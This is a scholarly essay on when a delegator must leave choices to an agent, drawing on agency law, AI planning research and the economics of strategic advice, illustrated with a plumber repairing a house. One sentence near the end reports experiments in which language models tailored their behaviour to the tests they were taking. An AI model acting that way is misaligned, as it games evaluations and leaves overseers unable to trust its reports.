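The seal becomes a problem if the addressee has died. The courier has no instructions for this and cannot ask for any. He cannot choose sensibly either, because he does not know whether he is carrying a love letter or an invoice. The first premise requires the agent to have what the delegator lacks, but here neither knows enough to decide well, since the sender does not know about the death.

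*Bartlett v. Sparkman* (1888), a Missouri case, began when Thad Sparkman's wife fell ill in April 1881 and he sent his brother John some fourteen miles to Poplar Bluff to fetch a Dr McCowen. John could not get McCowen, so he brought Dr Bartlett, who by John's account acted as if he was drunk and shared a bottle with him on the road. When Bartlett reached the house, Thad told him the trouble was over, and Bartlett sued for his ten-dollar fee. Judge Norton held that a jury should hear the claim. John could only have ridden fourteen miles back for further instructions or engaged another physician.

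Read strictly, the third premise fails here, because Thad could easily have told his brother John whom to fetch if McCowen was away. He did not, so once John reached Poplar Bluff he needed the freedom to choose, whether the gap in his instructions was unavoidable or an oversight. Someone who designs an agent should therefore ask which instructions could have covered the case, while a judge deciding who pays the doctor has to consider the instructions John actually received. Some choices cannot be written down in advance, however careful the delegator is, but the reasons for that are a separate matter.

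### How much the agent may decide

The premises support the agent's freedom only over decisions for which they all hold. Lord Goff drew a similar line for surgeons. A surgeon who operates without consent on someone knocked unconscious in an accident should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient regains consciousness, since the surgeon can then consult the patient about longer-term measures. The case before the House of Lords concerned a woman of 36 who could not consent because of a mental disability. When nobody expects the patient to become able to answer, Lord Goff said, the care that others may give without consent extends to routine dental treatment, and even to dressing her and putting her to bed. More decisions therefore fall to others the longer the delegator is unable to answer.

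The agent's freedom to act can also end abruptly. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *A. V. Wills & Sons v. Irby* (1923), a foreman may act for a distant employer in an emergency of extreme urgency when a worker has been injured. That authority did not cover hiring an undertaker for a worker who had been killed. Unlike care for an injured worker, the choice of undertaker can usually wait for the employer's reply.

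In ordinary business, agents have more discretion than necessity alone would give them. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials on American law, uses the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes, and considers whether he needs express authority to turn a half-inch socket anticlockwise, order parts, or open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. The rule it quotes gives an agent authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Ordering ordinary parts would normally qualify, even though the owner could have approved the order by telephone. In Lumen Learning's textbook, a hotel manager may reorder stationery without asking but may not rename the hotel. The hotel's owner could have ordered the stationery herself, so her dependence on the manager is weak, but she has good reason to delegate the task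 because it saves her trouble.

In an emergency the agent may even have to disobey an express order. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) permits this if disobedience is clearly in the principal's interest and there is too little time to communicate with her. For example, a plumber told to solder a joint may find that the copper will not take solder. If he cannot reach the owner, he must either leave the water running or find another way to achieve the result she wanted.

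The premises do not allow the agent to set goals of his own. In the blog summary by Institutional Robotics, an autonomous agent generates new goals as means to goals it already has. The plumber does this when he looks for a length of 15-millimetre pipe, but he wants the pipe only because the owner wants a dry house. Deciding that she should have a new boiler is different, because she has everything she needs to decide that herself.

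An agent that ranks another person's goals comes closer to choosing them. The plumber who finds wet wiring and cuts off the water puts the householder's safety ahead of her water supply. If she cannot be reached and the danger is immediate, all five premises may hold for that choice, in which case he has to rank her goals for her. But they are still her goals, and if she can answer the telephone, she decides how to rank them.

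### Whether some autonomy is always present

Falcone and Castelfranchi remark that an autonomous agent always has some openness, if only in adjusting its own movements. This seems to answer the counterexamples to their claim. The neighbour adjusts his grip as the key turns, and the clerk guides his pen. If these adjustments count as autonomy, the owner does need autonomous agents to unlock her door and sign her papers.

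This defence makes the claim trivial. A cleaner also adjusts her movements in a flat that her employer could easily have cleaned, so this minimal autonomy has no special connection with strong dependence. The remark also doesn't show that a delegator needs an autonomous agent. It only describes what she gets if she chooses one, and the builder with the crane didn't choose one.

The claim has content only if we are stricter about what counts as a decision. A workable test is that an agent has discretion over a choice only if it could leave the delegator better or worse off and her instructions do not settle it. The neighbour's choice of grip fails this test because the door opens either way.

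Other bodily adjustments are not trivial. A plumber who puts too much force on a seized valve may snap it and turn a leak into a flood, and a surgeon's pressure on an artery may decide whether the patient lives. Falcone and Castelfranchi are right that bodily adjustment is everywhere, but it supports their claim only where the result depends on it and the delegator could not have prescribed it. With this test the claim is no longer trivial, because it is true of the surgeon but not of the key-holder.

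### Acquiring the missing capacity

Better instructions and quicker answers change how the owner manages her dependence on the plumber, but they don't end it. She can end it by acquiring what she lacks. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe in their 2022 paper that whoever acquires a power becomes autonomous in that respect and may also gain power over others. An owner who learns to mend pipes no longer needs the plumber for her own leaks, and her neighbours may start to rely on her for theirs.

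She lacks both expertise and presence, so she has to acquire both before the deadline. Learning the trade would give her expertise and, with practice, manual skill, but she still couldn't see what is behind a wall a thousand kilometres away. Going to the house would let her see the damage and act on it at once, but she might not know how to fix the split pipe. A trained plumber who happened to be abroad would already have the expertise and would only need to fly there.

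Tools can shorten the list. A small camera on a cable, pushed through a hole in the plaster, shows the owner where the pipe has split. A push-fit coupling, which grips the pipe without solder, reduces the skill the repair requires. With both and a clear diagram, an owner who is at home might manage a repair she could not have done a generation ago.

A tool that supplies speed works differently, because it acts for her instead of making her faster. If she installs a valve that closes when a sensor on the floor gets wet, she has delegated the closing to a device that, like the thermostat, follows a fixed rule. She no longer depends on a person who can react quickly, but she now depends on the device, and she has in effect instructed an agent fully in advance.

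Whether she can acquire a capacity "in time" also depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose a course and a set of tools cost €1,500, a plumber charges €400 a visit, and the materials for doing the job herself cost €40. Each repair she does herself saves €360, so she recovers the cost of the course and tools with the fifth repair. Few people with one house will have five burst pipes, but a landlord with twenty flats may have them within a few winters. On the night of any particular leak, an untrained landlord still has to let the plumber choose. Over ten years she can avoid this by learning to do the repairs herself, so if she keeps calling him, she has decided that learning is not worthwhile.

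Some capacities cannot be acquired with any amount of money or time. A surgeon who needs an operation under general anaesthetic may know as much as the colleague who performs it, and she can discuss the plan with him beforehand in as much detail as she likes. But once she is asleep, he has to decide what to do about anything they did not foresee that cannot wait until she wakes.

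## When instructions given in advance are not enough

An owner who expected trouble could leave the plumber a note saying what to do for each place the pipe might have split, such as behind the washing machine or under the bath. If the note covered everything, the plumber would have nothing to decide, and the argument for his autonomy would fail at its third premise, that the delegator cannot put the choice into instructions beforehand. The note might fall short because it would have to be endless, or because the owner had not thought of everything. Researchers in artificial intelligence spent much of the late 1980s arguing about the length of such instructions, but unforeseen cases are the larger problem.

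### Instructions for a photocopier

Photocopier makers had a commercial reason to care about this problem. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, recalls how awkward it was for them if customers could use only three or four of a machine's functions, which competitors' machines also had. More detailed instructions risked overwhelming people. Someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first, and Duguid pictures a copier carrying set after set, each clarifying the one before. Xerox turned instead to a computerised help system.

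In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a Xerox research report that became a book in 1987, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied one such system by videotaping first-time users. The copier inferred the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then used that plan to interpret the user's next actions. But it could detect very little. If a mistaken action looked like a correct one, the copier moved on to the next step and the user went further astray.

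Suchman concluded that the meaning of an instruction depends on the circumstances in which someone follows it, and that supplying this meaning in advance is "an intractable problem". She described action as situated, meaning that it takes place in an environment that the person senses and changes while acting. *Plans* (2012), a chapter in the second edition of her book, opens with a European navigator who makes a plan and then follows it almost mechanically. Suchman denied that anyone sails like that. In the 1987 book, she compared a plan to a map, which helps travellers without controlling their movements.

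The tapes are good evidence that this help system failed newcomers, but they cannot show that every possible set of instructions would fail. The word "intractable" rests more on Suchman's theory of meaning than on anything she filmed. Designers can also change the environment until simple instructions work. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepts that a robot may follow a plan blindly if the task is simple and someone has carefully engineered its surroundings, conditions that rarely hold in an old house with a burst pipe.

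### Plans as advice, and robots without plans

In *What are plans for?* (1988), Philip Agre and David Chapman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew on ideas from sociology to distinguish two views of plans. A plan can be seen as a program that the agent executes, or as a communication that the agent follows the way people follow instructions in ordinary language. Their computer program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin dodges bees among sliding blocks of ice. It had no plan and chose each move based on what was happening on the screen.

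Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, adds that plans for people can be much simpler than the activity they describe, because their users are sensible and need instructions only where the right course is unclear. The owner's note could be as short as "stopcock in the street, key next door, mind the new tiles", because she is relying on the plumber for everything else.

Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that worked without a central plan or a model of the world. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes their control system as layers that run in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision, which Brooks took as evidence that sensible behaviour does not require a plan. This is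 fairly weak evidence about delegation, though, because wandering around an office is very different from producing a result that somebody else has asked for.

Brooks treated having a body as central to his approach, along with being situated. Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* argued in reply that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents, and proposed operating systems and databases as alternatives. This reply matters for the 1999 claim because that claim was mainly about software. A program that clears space on a shared disk is situated too, because other people keep adding and deleting files while it works.

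Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the older approach in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They saw no reason why a symbolic system, which stores and manipulates patterns that stand for things, could not sense, act and revise its plans as it went along. They also argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots were symbolic systems, since their internal states stood for things in their surroundings.

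Several replies appeared alongside the article. James Greeno and Joyce Moore asked whether the use of symbols was a special case of situated activity, or the other way round. Agre complained that the symbolic view was flexible enough to absorb any rival view. Readers often missed that Suchman did not deny that plans exist, but regarded them as resources for action rather than as what controls it. The editors of *The New Media Reader* cite her reply on this point.

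The dispute matters little to a delegator because it is about what happens inside an agent while it acts. An agent that revises a symbolic plan on the spot has as much local control as one that reacts without a plan. Even if Vera and Simon were right on every point, that would not show that the owner can write a complete note.

### Counting the branches

Suppose the house has twenty pipe joints, and the plumber may find each one dry, dripping, spraying or badly corroded. A note with a separate branch for every possible sequence of findings would need 4²⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion, and would take the owner almost 35,000 years to write at one branch a second.

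She could also write four lines: leave a dry joint alone, tighten a dripping one, remake a spraying one and cut out a corroded one. These cover all 1.1 trillion cases because the right treatment for one joint does not depend on the others. If she wants the whole run of pipe replaced once five joints are corroded, she adds a fifth line and the plumber keeps a count. The note has to approach the length of the full tree only if no shorter rule gives the right action for each exact pattern of findings.

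A classical planning program takes a starting state and a goal, and produces a course of action from one to the other. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes a planner that takes only the goal and produces a "universal plan", which specifies a reaction for each situation the planner anticipates. The environment's behavior then determines which part of the plan the robot carries out, so the robot can recover even from sabotage.

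In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argues that universal plans would usually be too large to store. He defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can execute immediately. He compares the number of such functions with the number of electronic circuits that could store one. Let *n* be the number of yes-or-no sensors, *a* the number of actions that the circuit can switch on or off, and *g* the number of two-input gates. There are (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans and at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans cannot be stored in a circuit with *g* gates.

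Two yes-or-no sensors can register the four conditions of a joint, so the house needs 40 sensors. These can show 2⁴⁰ combinations, the same 1.1 trillion as before. Suppose the plan only has to specify whether to call a second plumber, so *a* is 1. For the number of circuits to match the number of plans, *g* has to reach about 15 billion. According to Ginsberg, a plan generally needs on the order of 2^n gates, so each extra sensor roughly doubles its size.

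The count applies to functions picked at random, and the owner's four-line rule is one of the rare functions with a short description. Ginsberg knew such exceptions existed but doubted that useful plans would be among them. His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations.

Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program that could handle 45 blocks in any of about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a control circuit of 152 gates. Blockhead copies a model stack from the bottom up. It places a visual marker on the block to copy, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in place. Then it moves the marker up one block. It doesn't matter which blocks were on top, so the circuit never has to distinguish the arrangements that Ginsberg counted.

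The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds and tracks the blocks. Chapman let the visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of extracting them from an image. Ginsberg had already objected to a solution by Nils Nilsson that relied on sensors designed for the problem, including one that measured how much of "fruitcake" was complete. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Chapman's system, since most of its visual operations would be useful for other tasks, but the visual system still does some of the work that the plan would otherwise have to do.

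His more general reply is stronger. The same count would prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an astronomically large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure, and most of the tasks people delegate have structure too.

Schoppers also replied with *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), which defended using more storage to save time in choosing a response. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he reported that in a world of N blocks with roughly N^N states, his plans grew only as N³. They used variables, so a single line about "block x" could serve for every block. Going from 9 blocks to 18 raises the number of states from about 390 million to about 4 × 10²², but makes the plan only about eight times as large.

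Structure does not always help this much. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved that for some families of problems no universal plan can have all of three properties: being small, being quick to apply, and being certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They showed how to turn logical puzzles into planning problems, so that a plan with all three properties would solve every puzzle of a given size quickly. The proof assumes that there is no collapse of the "polynomial hierarchy", a ranking of problems by computational difficulty. Most specialists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

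The delegator can have any two of the three properties if she gives up the third. She can write an enormous table that the agent can consult quickly, a short procedure that may take the agent a very long time to apply, or a short, quick rule that sometimes misses a solution. Jonsson and Backstrom warn against reading their result too negatively, because an efficient universal plan exists for any problem whose shortest solution a computer can find quickly. The theorem therefore shows that complete instructions are sometimes impractical, but it is no reason to think that mending pipes is one of those cases.

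### Whether a short rule removes discretion

If a short rule covers every case, its author seems to have decided everything beforehand, leaving no discretion to the agent who applies it. This is a serious objection to the 1999 claim, because the rule that solves the branching problem would also remove the need for the agent's autonomy. The objection is correct about many rules. The plumber has no more discretion than a thermostat if he can recognise the four conditions at a glance and the four treatments are routine.

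But a short rule can also leave every decision to the agent. "Do whatever a competent plumber would do" covers every house, but the plumber must still work out what to do in each one, so it is still open delegation. Whether a rule removes discretion depends on how much the agent must still work out to apply it.

A planning program is a harder case. Jonsson and Backstrom's short but slow procedure is a planner of fixed size that finds a shortest route to the goal, outputs the first step, and repeats this after every move. The person who installs it may not know what it will do in a given situation until she runs it, though one could say she decided every move, since it always makes the same move in the same situation. By contrast, she can read the line about corroded joints in the four-line note and object to it in advance. When she installs the planner, she chooses the goal and a way of searching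 but leaves the choice of means to the agent, which is the middle level of autonomy in Falcone and Castelfranchi's scheme.

A short rule may also exist without the delegator knowing it. If the plumber writes the four-line rule because the owner knows nothing about joints, the plumber made the choices in it, even if he made them years ago. The same is true of a manufacturer that builds the rule into a repair robot. The robot needs no discretion in either case, but the owner still hasn't decided how to treat a corroded joint.

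### When testing a condition takes judgement

The four-line rule works only if the plumber can tell which line applies. If the plumber has to plan how to find out, Falcone and Castelfranchi count even a fully specified conditional order as an open delegation.

Suppose the owner writes "if the leak is behind a wall, open that wall". The plumber must still choose which wall to open first, and his choice affects her bill. He puts the probability that the leak is behind the kitchen wall at 0.5, the hall wall at 0.3 and the bathroom wall at 0.2. Opening and repairing them costs €200, €50 and €400 respectively. If he tries them in order of probability, the expected cost is 200 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 400, or €305. If he starts with the hall and then tries the kitchen, it is 50 + 0.7 × 200 + 0.2 × 400, or €270.

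She could settle that too, by telling the plumber to divide each probability by the cost and start with the highest result. But he got the probabilities from stains, sounds and the age of the pipes, and he would need further instructions for weighing those. As with the copier, each set of instructions requires another, until one relies on a test that takes no judgement. If he has a moisture meter, for example, she can tell him to open the wall with the highest reading.

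Falcone and Castelfranchi are right that a conditional order can conceal an open delegation, but it does so only when testing the condition involves a choice that matters. Better instruments can remove an agent's need for discretion without making the delegator any less dependent on the agent.

### Situations that nobody described

A rule can cover values its author never imagined. If the owner writes "fit a pressure reducer if the pressure is above 5 bar", the plumber knows what to do at 7.3 bar, even though the owner never thought of that number. Likewise, a thermostat switches on the boiler on the coldest night on record. In both cases, the author named the right variable and the rule covers its whole range.

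The plumber might instead open the wall and find old lagging that may contain asbestos. The note covers the condition of the joints but not what surrounds them. Its instruction to cut corroded joints still applies, and following it could spread asbestos fibres through the house. Adding more values for the note's existing variables would not help, because the relevant variable is missing.

Ginsberg's counting argument does not address this problem, because he assumes that the sensors supply enough information to determine the right action. Every situation in his table therefore already has a complete description. His informal example is more useful. Schoppers had imagined a wandering baby who knocks over a robot's blocks, and Ginsberg considers what he would do if the baby kept moving the same block. He might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and it would matter whose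 baby it was. A description that gives only the blocks' positions would leave that out.

Chapman's reply does not solve the problem either. He admits that Pengi cannot recognize some kinds of novel situation, though he considers this a limitation of that program, which learning might overcome. Schoppers also promised appropriate reactions only for "anticipated situations". Ginsberg, however, grants that one can plan for all reasonably likely contingencies, and even vaguely likely ones. The third premise therefore often fails for routine work, where experience has shown what can go wrong. It holds most reliably for rare events and for places that nobody has examined before.

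The owner could add "in any other case, stop and call me" to cover everything the instructions left out, but the plumber would still have to recognise that he is in another case. Ginsberg points out that an agent with an approximate plan can reliably recognise where the plan goes wrong only if someone has labelled those situations explicitly, and nobody can label a situation that nobody has thought of. *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation* (2004) describes an agent that reports failure when it can find no appropriate action. This works when the rule prescribes no action, but with the lagging it prescribes the wrong one.

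A plumber who knows about asbestos will stop even if the note doesn't tell him to, because he knows more than it contains and cares what happens to the people in the house. A machine that only matches joints to the note's four lines will go ahead and cut. Even for the plumber, stopping is safe only if the situation can wait. If water is still pouring through the ceiling, stopping to call the owner may ruin the room below.

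## When reports cannot carry the agent's knowledge and expertise

Suppose the plumber has stopped the water, so a phone call no longer puts the ceiling at risk. He must now decide how much of the old pipework to replace. The argument for his autonomy depends here on its fourth premise, that he cannot send the choice back to the owner and get a usable answer in time. Since he has plenty of time and a working telephone, the premise holds only if his report would not enable her to decide well.

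An agent may know too much to pass on, the delegator may need training to understand it, or the agent may be unable to put it into words. The agent may also have a motive to distort the report, a possibility Falcone and Castelfranchi excluded by assuming an agent who wants to help. Economists have built much of their theory of delegation around that motive.

### Facts of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against having a central authority plan the whole economy. He contrasted scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Nearly everyone, he wrote, has some knowledge of the second kind that nobody else has. He argued that people cannot pass this knowledge to a central authority as statistics, so the planner has to find some way of leaving the decisions that depend on it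 to the "man on the spot".

This argument is weak when applied to a single leak. "The split is under the bath" is a fact of time and place, and the plumber can tell the owner in three seconds. Hayek's concern was with statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and an owner talking to a plumber doesn't need them.

The difficulty returns when there are many agents. A firm might have 400 plumbers, each making 30 choices a day that a manager could make instead after a two-minute call. The calls would take 400 hours a day, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of 50 managers. If the plumbers sent photographs that a manager could judge in ten seconds, four or five managers would be enough. So the strength of Hayek's argument depends partly on the price of communication, which has fallen a lot since 1945.

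Hayek also saw that the man on the spot cannot decide solely on his "limited but intimate knowledge" of his surroundings, a point highlighted in Econlib's study guide, *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The plumber doesn't know that the owner plans to sell. If she leaves the choice to him, she has to tell him, but "I'm selling in the spring" is much shorter than a description of every pipe in the house. Local knowledge is a reason to leave the choice to the agent when the delegator can state her aims in a sentence and the agent would need an hour to describe what he sees.

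In a later book, Hayek described a merchant's special knowledge as knowledge of circumstances "or, perhaps, a technique of ascertaining those circumstances in a given field" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). The technique is harder to pass on than the facts. A plumber looks for green stains on copper and listens for a hiss behind plaster, but the owner does not know which facts to ask for. She couldn't tell what was important in a report of everything he noticed, and he would have to use his expertise to select the important facts for her.

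### Knowledge that is costly to pass on

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, classify knowledge, including both facts and skills, by how hard it is to transfer from one person to another. Specific knowledge is hard to transfer, and general knowledge is easy. They use the distinction to explain how markets and firms assign the right to decide. A firm can ensure that whoever makes a decision has the knowledge it requires, either by transferring the knowledge to the person with the right to decide or by transferring that right to the person with the knowledge.

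The owner should leave the choice to the plumber if that would cost her less than learning enough to decide for herself. She may lose money by letting him decide because his aims differ from hers or because he does not know hers. The cost of learning includes the mistakes she would make after a hurried lesson. If she would need forty hours of lessons at €60 an hour, learning would cost at least €2,400, and she does better to let him decide even if he fits €300 worth of pipe that she did not need. If a photograph and a ten-minute call would tell her enough, learning would cost perhaps €10 and she should decide for herself.

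T depends on the listener. A master plumber stranded abroad would understand "pinholes at the elbow, the straight runs are sound" at once, whereas an owner who has never seen a corroded elbow would first need an explanation. With software, the difference can be extreme. Engineers can copy a trained neural network's parameters to another machine in minutes, but a person who reads those parameters learns almost nothing.

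Moving the decision to the agent has drawbacks too, since the delegator may have to reveal a good deal about herself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists "contextuality" among the task features that bear on delegation, meaning how much background the agent needs and how sensitive that background is. An owner might reasonably hesitate to tell a plumber, or a plumbing company's software, how much money she has and when the house will be empty.

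The fourth premise holds strictly only if T exceeds anything the owner can spend before the deadline, so comparing T with D does not establish that the agent must decide. If the owner could spend T in time, she is only choosing the less demanding arrangement. That is a good reason to give the agent autonomy, but the 1999 claim requires more.

### Expertise that its holder cannot fully state

Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*, he worked out how a cyclist stays upright. For a given angle of lean, the cyclist has to steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help anyone ride.

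If the plumber's expertise is tacit in this sense, he can't convey it by telephone, however long the call. This seems to be the strongest case for letting him choose, because it doesn't depend on the price of a call. But he can still report, because an expert who can't explain his reasons can usually state a conclusion, such as "replace everything upstairs", and the owner can then say yes or no.

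She cannot combine his conclusion with what she alone knows. Suppose he says that the upstairs pipes "won't last". If he means that they will probably burst within a year, she should replace them before the sale, but if he means ten years, she can leave them to the buyer and say so in the contract. But an experienced plumber may be able to put a number on his feeling without knowing where the feeling comes from. If he puts the chance of a burst before the sale at 0.05 and the damage would cost €8,000, she can compare an expected loss of €400 with the price of new pipes.

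Polanyi himself noted that we can communicate more of what we know if we have the means to express it. His example was a police collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness can assemble a face that he could not describe. Whether knowledge is tacit therefore depends partly on the tools available for expressing it. A set of photographs of corroded joints, graded from mild to severe, might likewise let the plumber report a degree of corrosion that is hard to describe in words.

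Tacit expertise most clearly rules out a report when the expert has no separate conclusion to state. A surgeon adjusting the pressure of a blade from moment to moment is in this position, and a report would also come too late. An expert deciding how much pipe to replace can state a conclusion, but the owner has difficulty judging whether to believe it.

### Reports from an agent who wants more

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what became the standard model of advice from an interested party. Let *s* be the share of the old pipework that the plumber ought to replace, given everything the owner cares about. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and only the plumber knows *s*. If he replaces a share *a*, the owner's loss is (*a* − *s*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The plumber is paid by the metre, so he would like to replace *s* + *b*.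 In a house with 100 metres of old pipe, *b* = 0.1 means that he wants to replace ten metres more than he should.

If she decides without his information, her best choice is to replace half. Her expected loss is then the average of (*s* − ½)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she leaves the choice to him entirely, he always overshoots by *b*, so she loses *b*², which is 0.010 when *b* = 0.1.

She might prefer to hear his report and then decide. But she cannot trust an exact figure, because he would say 60% when the right share was 50%. If she learned to subtract ten points, he would add twenty. Only a vaguer report can be credible.

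Suppose he says only "a little" or "a lot", and switches from one to the other when the right share is *x*. After "a little" she replaces *x*/2, the middle of the range from 0 to *x*, and after "a lot" she replaces (1 + *x*)/2. At the switching point he must be indifferent between the two, so the share he wants, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = ½ − 2b.

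At *b* = 0.1 he switches from "a little" to "a lot" at 0.3, so she replaces 15% after "a little" and 65% after "a lot". Choosing the midpoint of a range of length L adds L³/12 to her expected loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

A finer report would help her, but it is not credible here. A report with *n* grades is possible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so three grades require *b* below about 0.083, and even two require *b* below 0.25. At *b* = 0.3 the plumber would say "a lot" whatever he found, so the owner would learn nothing.

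| What the owner does | Expected loss at b = 0.1 | Expected loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decides uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hears his report, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Leaves the choice to him entirely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Leaves the choice to him up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

Wouter Dessein compared reporting with delegation in 2002. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarises his result as showing that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the delegator's. In this example, full delegation is better than an uninformed decision by the delegator as long as *b* is below 1/√12, about 0.289.

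Letting the plumber choose also beats the report whenever the report can carry any information. With *n* grades, the owner's expected loss is 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3. With two or more grades, the second term alone is at least *b*², which is her loss if he chooses. His bias affects both his report and his work, but it harms the report more. At *b* = 0.01, when he wants only one metre too many, her expected loss is about 0.0033 with the best report, which has seven grades, and 0.0001 if he chooses. So a delegator who doesn't quite trust an agent, and therefore listens to his advice but makes the decision herself, has usually chosen the worse arrangement.

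But if *b* is zero, he has no reason to distort his report, and she loses nothing whichever of them decides. The model therefore does not support the 1999 claim for the helpful agents Falcone and Castelfranchi had in mind. The case for leaving the choice to such agents must rest on knowledge that is difficult or impossible to pass on.

The result also depends on the plumber choosing his words for their effect. If he sincerely believes that houses need more new pipe than they do, and always says what he believes, the owner can subtract his usual excess and get the right answer. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they warn that a designer may give a system an imperfect objective, which amounts to a *b* without greed. Such a system could still report accurately. However, they also cite experiments in which language models tailored their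 behaviour to the tests they were taking, so software may also report strategically, at least in controlled settings.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that reports are free to send and cannot be verified. If the plumber can send photographs of every joint, and the owner can interpret them, his bias no longer limits what she learns. She could also pay someone with no stake in the job. With an honest surveyor who reported only in three equal grades, her expected loss would be 1/108, or about 0.0093, slightly less than the 0.01 she would lose by letting the plumber decide for himself at *b* = 0.1.

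### A ceiling on the agent's choice

The owner can let the plumber choose within limits instead of deciding herself or giving the plumber full discretion. Bengt Holmström, who studied delegation in the late 1970s and 1980s, asked which set of actions a delegator should allow an agent to choose from. Because this plumber always wants to do too much, the natural limit is a ceiling, such as "replace whatever you think necessary, up to 90%".

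Call the ceiling *c*. It stops the plumber from doing what he wants whenever the right share is above *c* − *b*. In all those cases he replaces exactly *c*, so the best ceiling is the average of the right shares for which it binds. They run from *c* − *b* to 1, so

c = (1 + c − b)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

At *b* = 0.1 the ceiling is 90%, and it binds whenever the right share is above 80%. Below that point, which covers a proportion 1 − 2*b* of cases, he overshoots by *b* as before, and this contributes *b*²(1 − 2*b*) to her expected loss. Above it, his error shifts steadily from *b* too much to *b* too little, which contributes 2*b*³/3. Adding the two gives

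b² − (4/3)b³,

or about 0.0087 at *b* = 0.1 and 0.054 at *b* = 0.3.

The ceiling improves on free rein because *b*³ is positive, and it improves on deciding uninformed for every *b* below ½. At *b* = ½ the ceiling is ½, so the plumber always replaces half the pipes, just as the uninformed owner would. When *b* is between 0 and ½, she should give him some room, but less the more his interests differ from hers. At *b* = 0.3, the owner does worse by giving the plumber free rein than by deciding uninformed, but a ceiling of 70% makes her expected loss 35% lower than if she decided uninformed.

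When a delegator strongly depends on an expert, then, the expert's bias is a reason to limit his discretion, but it has to be much larger to be a reason to remove it. To set the limit, she has to know which way he leans and roughly how far. A plumber who works for a fixed fee will want to do too little, so he needs a minimum amount of work rather than a maximum. An owner who doesn't know which way the plumber leans cannot use the formula.

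The exact figures depend on the squared losses and on every share being equally likely. Under a 90% ceiling, the plumber cannot replace all the pipes even when every one is rotten. Squared error counts the ten metres left in place as a small mistake, but one of them might flood the house again. A sensible owner would let the plumber exceed the ceiling if he sent her evidence and she approved. He would then need to call her only when he wanted to replace more than 90%, which is when she has most reason to doubt him.

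### Formal and real authority

An owner who insists on approving all decisions may still have little control over them. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. In Park's summary, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative.

In their model, both parties can put effort into finding out which action is best. Suppose the owner keeps the right to decide and has a 20% chance of working out what the house needs, while the plumber has a 60% chance. If she finds out, she decides. If only he does, which happens 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse and their interests overlap enough. In the remaining 32% of cases, neither of them knows, and they leave the old pipes alone. The plumber's proposal therefore settles about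 71% of the informed decisions, even though the owner holds the right to decide.

The owner could take back real authority by studying plumbing until her own chance of knowing what to do was 0.8. But the plumber's findings would then affect the outcome only a fifth of the time instead of four fifths, so he would have a quarter as much reason to look. Giving him the formal right to decide restores his motive, but he will sometimes get his way when she knew better.

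Her right to overrule him also affects what he tells her. At *b* = 0.1, she would gain by promising to approve any proposal up to 90%, because he would then propose the share he wanted, which is better for her than a vague report. But once he has proposed 60%, she can infer that the right share is 50% and is tempted to cut his figure. If he expects this, he pads the figure, and she again learns only "a little" or "a lot". She benefits from his knowledge only if he believes she will keep her promise.

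Real authority makes the fourth premise less important. The owner may answer the plumber's question in time, but if her answer is always "do as you suggest", he has made the choice, regardless of who has the right to make it. This supports Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument, because a delegator who lacks expertise often leaves decisions to the agent without intending to. However, she still limits his choice if she refuses any proposal above 90%.

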